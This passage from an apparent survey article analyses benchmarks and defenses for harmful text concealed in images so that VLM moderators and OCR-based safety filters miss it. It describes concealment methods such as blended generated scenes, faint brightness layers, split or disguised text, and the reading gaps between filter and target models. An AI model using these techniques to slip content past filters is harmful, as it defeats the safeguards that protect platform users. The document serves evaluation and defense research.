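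ScaleGuard needs ten views per image, and its developers didn't report how long this takes. The small views can use few tokens. On a service that counts 28-pixel patches, as Claude does, a 512-pixel square uses 361 image tokens and a 64-pixel square uses 9. All ten views would use 763 tokens, about twice as many as the large one alone. But ten separate requests also require ten prompts and produce ten answers, and some services enlarge very small images before counting the tokens.

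A filter could save money by making extra copies only when the model gives an uncertain answer. Vohra and Xu tested this approach with Claude on small details in photographs. Sending enlarged sections only after an uncertain answer used 62% to 70% of the image tokens needed to send them every time, and accuracy came within 1.4 percentage points. This approach would be less useful for Decoy Font because the outlines form a complete and sensible text, so a model that reads them is unlikely to give an uncertain answer.

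Training may eventually make the extra image copies unnecessary. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate an unmodified version of itself that also received the reduced image and the correct text. The trained model scored 88.6 on the moderation pictures from the original image alone, but its score on document questions fell from 95.9 to 93.0. If a company trained its target model this way but left an older version in the filter, the target model could read text that the filter missed, even if both preprocessed images identically.

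## SmuggleBench and AdvSpot: text that people read and VLM moderators miss

Some online platforms use a VLM to moderate the pictures that people post. The model checks the image directly for rule violations, so the platform doesn't need a separate OCR engine. If the model approves the picture, other people see it.

Here the gap in reading ability is between a person and a VLM. This is closer to the image spam of 2006 than to evading a filter that protects a model, because the sender has to keep the message readable for people. It still matters for OCR filters, since an obvious way to improve one is to replace Tesseract or EasyOCR with a VLM. The filter would then miss whatever text its VLM misses, but this defeats it only if the target model can read that text.

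### Nine kinds of concealment

DecoyBench measured this gap for a single typeface. *Making MLLMs Blind* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced SmuggleBench, a set of 1,700 images that conceal harmful text in nine ways. In six of them, the text is hard to read because it is tiny, partly covered, handwritten, low in contrast, in artistic lettering, or blended into a scene by an image generator. The other three leave the text legible but disguise its meaning by placing it in a mass of other text, putting it on an everyday object such as a receipt, or splitting it between parts of the picture. The team generated the low-contrast images and the blended scenes, and collected the rest online.

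Three people checked each image, and the team kept it only if at least two agreed on the text in it. The checkers were presumably looking for hidden text, so their agreement doesn't show that someone scrolling past would notice it.

Each model had to transcribe any text it could see and then label the image safe or unsafe. GPT-5 judged 98.6% of the images safe and extracted the harmful text from 21.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 84.5% safe and extracted the harmful text from 36.5%. These averages weight the nine classes equally, though the blended scenes make up 400 of the images. If every image counts equally, the extraction rates fall to about 15% for GPT-5 and 28% for Gemini.

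The extraction measure may also be too lenient. It counts an output as a success if it contains every character of the harmful text, apparently in any order, so a model that wrote "board game" would get credit for reading "bread".

Larger models did little better. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the model with 8 billion parameters judged 91.9% of the images safe, and the one with 235 billion judged 90.4% safe. The team also tested more than two dozen models on about 170 of the images, roughly a tenth of the set. Claude Opus 4.5 did best but still judged 82.4% of them safe. Four Qwen3-VL models that reason at length before answering judged 92% to 96% safe, compared with 84% to 89% for the ordinary versions. Differences of a few points mean little in a sample this small, but longer reasoning clearly didn't solve the problem.

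### Text that a model reads and still approves

A moderator can approve a harmful image because it can't read the text, or because it reads the text and sees no harm in it. Better reading would help only in the first case. The two groups of images give quite different results:

| Model | Hard to read: judged safe | Hard to read: text extracted | Disguised meaning: judged safe | Disguised meaning: text extracted |
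|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 9.9% | 98.7% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9% | 22.6% | 83.7% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.1% | 15.5% | 89.7% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 90.4% | 16.8% | 90.3% | 59.9% |

When the text was hard to read, the main problem was that the models failed to read it. In the second group, GPT-5 extracted the text from 45.1% of the images but judged only 1.3% of the images unsafe. It therefore extracted the text and still approved the image in at least 43.8% of cases, or about 97% of the images whose text it extracted. For Gemini, the minimum is 47.9% of the images, or about three-quarters of those whose text it extracted.

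The disguise may have kept the models from recognising the text's harmful meaning. The models' standard for harm may also have been different from the team's, or looser. Testing the same words in plain type would have helped to separate these explanations, but Li, Ma and colleagues didn't report such a test. Their images therefore show that a model can transcribe harmful text and approve it, but not how much of this is due to the disguise.

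An earlier study, *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), did include plain versions. The team generated 1,571 scenes that concealed hateful words or symbols. Six moderation classifiers recognised at most 24.5% of them, and nine VLMs at most 10.2%. But Google's SafeSearch and Microsoft's Moderation API also missed all 23 hateful words in plain images, so their failure on the scenes is weak evidence about the effect of concealment. The Q16 classifier's results are better evidence, because it flagged 70% of the words in plain images but 21% of the scenes that concealed them.

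People also had trouble finding some of the messages in these scenes. The annotators noticed 1,031 messages in the original images, but found the other 540 only with blurred or reduced copies.

Moderation models can also miss a message when there is no image. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) describes typographic emphasis in text that people notice but moderation systems often overlook.

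### False alarms and training on concealed text

A moderator that flagged every image as unsafe would score perfectly on SmuggleBench's 1,700 harmful images. Li, Ma and colleagues also collected 1,700 harmless images from the web, but reported false-alarm rates for only two Qwen models. It is therefore unclear whether Gemini flagged more harmful images than GPT-5 because it recognised them better or because it was more likely to flag any image.

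In one experiment, the team gave Qwen3-VL-235B more detailed instructions, telling it to look for odd textures, transcribe even tiny text and consider hidden meanings before deciding. This lowered the share of harmful images it judged safe from 90.4% to 83.2%, and raised false alarms from 1.5% to 4.2%. The share of texts it extracted hardly changed, so the instructions mostly affected its judgement. For text split between parts of the picture, the share judged safe fell from 91% to 76%, while extraction rose by only one percentage point. For the blended scenes, the share judged safe stayed at 99%.

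Training had a much larger effect. The team trained an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on half of the harmful and half of the harmless images, and tested it on the rest:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful images judged safe | 95.0% | 13.5% |
| Harmful text extracted | 24.8% | 34.9% |
| Harmless images judged unsafe | 1.6% | 8.2% |

After training, the model flagged 86.5% of the harmful images but extracted the text from only 34.9%, so it flagged at least 51.6% of the harmful images without extracting their text. The team attributes this to the model having learned what such images tend to look like. This is similar to the 2007 idea of treating noise as evidence of spam, and it also risks flagging harmless images. For every million harmless images a platform receives, the increase in false alarms would raise the number wrongly flagged from about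 16,000 to about 82,000.

The harmless images in this test were ordinary pictures from the web. A stricter test would hide harmless words in the same ways as the harmful ones, such as a birthday greeting blended into a forest. This would distinguish models that can read the hidden words from models that rely on style, which would flag the greeting too.

*Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) came closer to such a test, using the scenes from *Hate in Plain Sight* and similar scenes that concealed digits. Its detector makes seven versions of each image, including a blurred one and one that emphasises edges, and compares them with a library of known hateful words and symbols. It learns which versions to rely on for each image. The detector accepted 90.6% of the scenes with digits as harmless. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on harmful and harmless images, was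 93.2%, which implies that it flagged about 96% of the harmful ones.

The detector still wrongly flagged nearly one in ten scenes with digits. Digits also look different from most words and symbols, so the result may not carry over to harmless words. A library can identify only the messages someone has added to it, so it suits a platform with a list of known slurs better than one that needs to read arbitrary sentences.

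### Posts that need both the picture and the caption

The CamHarmTI benchmark tests models' reading and judgement on more than 4,500 posts. Each post pairs a short text with a picture that conceals a word, and together the word and the text convey something harmful. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, made three kinds of picture. In the first, objects such as shells spell the word. In the second, the arrangement of a scene suggests it. In the third, slight differences in brightness form the letters. The researchers also showed the models the words in plain black type.

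These are the shares of concealed words that each reader recognised:

| Reader | Plain type | Objects | Arrangement of the scene | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People told to look for a word | – | 97.0% | 95.8% | 98.3% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 90.6% | 0.3% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.7% | 84.4% | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| Grok 4 | 97.7% | 88.7% | 1.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100% | 70.4% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
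| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training | – | 97.8% | 89.3% | 76.4% |

(The study's abstract gives GPT-4o 2.1% for the arranged scenes, but in the full results the model with that score is LLaVA-1.5-7B.)

The models read words made of objects fairly well, so unusual letters alone don't explain the failures. The models failed when a word was visible only in the picture as a whole. Shrinking the pictures helped the three models tested this way, as it helped with the shaded layer of Decoy Font.

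The human scores in the table come from four people who knew that each picture contained a word. Another 114 people, who were not told about hidden words, judged whether posts were harmful. They recognised the harm in 64% to 89% of cases, depending on the kind of picture and whether they used a phone or a computer. The gap between people and models is still large, but the near-perfect human scores overstate how many people would notice the message in everyday use.

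Reading the word didn't guarantee the right judgement. GPT-4o read every word in plain type but judged only 73.2% of those posts harmful. On the arranged scenes, the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised 0.5% of the words but judged 30.8% of the posts harmful, so it must have reached nearly all of those verdicts without reading the word. The study doesn't give a false-alarm rate, so some of these correct verdicts may come from a general tendency to flag posts.

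The last row of the table shows that a VLM can learn to read such pictures. The team trained only its vision encoder, using 500 posts of each kind. Training just the encoder's early layers worked nearly as well. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt barely changed how well three other models read the pictures. This suggests that the models failed mainly because of how they processed the image, and that a larger language model wouldn't fix this.

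Reading improved much more than it did on SmuggleBench, probably because the test was narrower. The training and test images were made with the same three methods, and each image hid a single word. If some words appeared in both sets, the model could also have learned which words to expect.

### AdvSpot and newer models

AdvSpot, which *ArmorOCR* introduced in August 2026, tests only reading. It has 383 images with 13 types of difficult text, including mirrored words, blurred photographs and letters made of dots. Two people independently marked and transcribed the text in each image, and the team kept only the passages on which both people agreed. Each question points to a specific piece of text, for instance by describing the object it is on. This makes the task easier than moderation, where nobody tells the model there is anything to find.

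Even so, GPT-5.1 answered only 26.5% of the questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Flash answered 45.2%. The team trained Qwen3-VL-8B for such images, and the resulting model, ArmorOCR, scored 57.1%, up from 29.8%.

The overall scores hide a large difference between types of image. In five of the 13 types, other shapes form the letters or run across them. These are letters made of symbols, dots or lines, letters under a pattern, and words blended into generated scenes. The other eight types include small, rotated, handwritten and blurred text. Combining the published scores for each type gives these approximate averages:

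| Model | All questions | Five types with patterns or blended scenes | Other eight types |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.5% | 19% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.9% | 4% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.2% | 23% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 47.6% | 21% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 35.0% | 5% | 55% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.8% | 11% | 42% |
| ArmorOCR | 57.1% | 67% | 47% |

The newer models from OpenAI and Google read the eight more ordinary types better than their predecessors did. Neither improved on the patterns, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4%, down from GPT-5.1's 19%. Each type has only 30 to 35 examples, but that drop is too large to dismiss easily. Even newer models don't seem to have overcome the problem, since GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also did badly on Peng and colleagues' moderation pictures.

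A separate experiment confirms that how the text looks causes most of these failures. It used 500 pairs of images, one clear and one altered, with the same words in the same places. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 99.4% of the questions correctly on the clear images and 25.8% on the altered ones. When the text was mirrored, the model still located the words almost perfectly but read only 2% of them. When the text was blended into a scene, the model often failed to locate the words as well.

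### Training on transformed views

ArmorOCR's training uses two copies of Qwen3-VL-8B, a teacher and a student. The student receives the original image, while the teacher receives a version with easier-to-read text, such as a smaller or rotated copy, along with the correct text and a description of how the team altered the image. A larger model selects the most useful version from five kinds of transformation.

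The student then writes an answer. For each token, both copies calculate how likely every possible token is, given what the student has written so far. In the part of the response that contains the recognised text, training reduces this difference between them:

difference = sum over all tokens of P(teacher) × ln[P(teacher) / P(student)]

Suppose the hidden word is "bread" and is a single token. The teacher gives it a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.1, and we count everything else as one alternative. The difference is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If training raises the student's probability to 0.8, the difference falls to about 0.04. Over many examples, the student learns to give the teacher's answer from the original image, so it no longer needs the transformed version when it is in use.

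This stage raised accuracy on AdvSpot from 29.8% to 46.8%. When the teacher received the extra information but no transformed image, accuracy reached only 34.7%, so most of the benefit depended on the transformed view. In a second stage, the model generated eight answers to each prompt, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for locating the text and reading it correctly. This raised accuracy to 57.1%. The model did about as well as before on three ordinary OCR tests.

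Most of the improvement came from the five types with patterns or blended scenes, all of which were in the training images. On the other eight, accuracy rose only from about 42% to 47%, well below Gemini 3.6 Flash. The model could handle new variants of the patterns it had learned, but that is an easier test than a new kind of concealment.

On SmuggleBench's six hard-to-read classes, with every image counted equally, training raised the share of texts ArmorOCR extracted only slightly, from 13.3% to 17.1%. Gemini 3 Flash reached 18.4% without this training. ArmorOCR became slightly worse at reading handwritten and partly covered text, and more than half of its overall gain came from the blended scenes, where the share it extracted rose from 0% to 8.2%.

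That 8.2% is surprisingly low, given that ArmorOCR correctly answered 82.9% of AdvSpot's questions about blended scenes. AdvSpot's questions direct the model to the text, which probably helps. The words may also be fainter in SmuggleBench. *ControlTrace* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of faintness using 3,000 scenes that hid four-letter words and invented words at three levels of visibility. A VLM given three blurred copies along with the original read 92.3% of the most visible words and 17.6% of the faintest.

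### Recovering the hidden pattern first

Liu and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the black-and-white pattern that had guided the image generator. Giving a VLM this reconstruction raised its accuracy on the words from 2.6% to 61.6% and added only 7.4 milliseconds per image. The blurred copies did about as well overall, at 63.4%, but the reconstruction was better for the faintest words.

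The network's performance depends heavily on the kind of images it was trained on. When the hidden shapes came from a generator with a different control method, the VLM recognised 4.8% of them in the network's reconstructions, compared with 22.6% in blurred copies. A platform can't control which generator its users choose, so blurring may be safer for images of unknown origin.

The language prior also helped, evidently by letting the model complete some words from partial evidence. When the team replaced real words with anagrams, accuracy with the reconstructions fell by 31.8 percentage points.

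A VLM can also transform an image while answering. In *VACoT*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to request a crop, a rotation, a smaller copy or another change when it had difficulty. On the hidden-text images from *SemVink*, the model answered 74.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 4.5% for its base model. On the team's own set of 100 difficult questions, it scored 55%, close to ArmorOCR's 56%. GPT-5 scored 17%, but the team had deliberately written questions that GPT-5 would get wrong.

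Repeated transformations take time. On AdvSpot, another model that processes images while answering needed 47 seconds per question, compared with 0.8 seconds for ArmorOCR. It would probably be too slow to check every picture on a busy platform, but it could be used for a second check of doubtful images.

### When one VLM reads for another

These benchmarks don't directly measure how often an OCR filter would fail, because the target model may well miss the same words as a VLM used as the filter. But two VLMs can differ a good deal in what they read. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the text from 44.4% of SmuggleBench's handwritten images and GPT-5 from 15.8%, so Gemini succeeded where GPT-5 failed on at least 28.6% of them. On AdvSpot, Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on at least 24.7% of the questions. If the weaker model in either pair filtered images for the stronger one, it would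 miss text that the stronger one can read in roughly that share of similar images.
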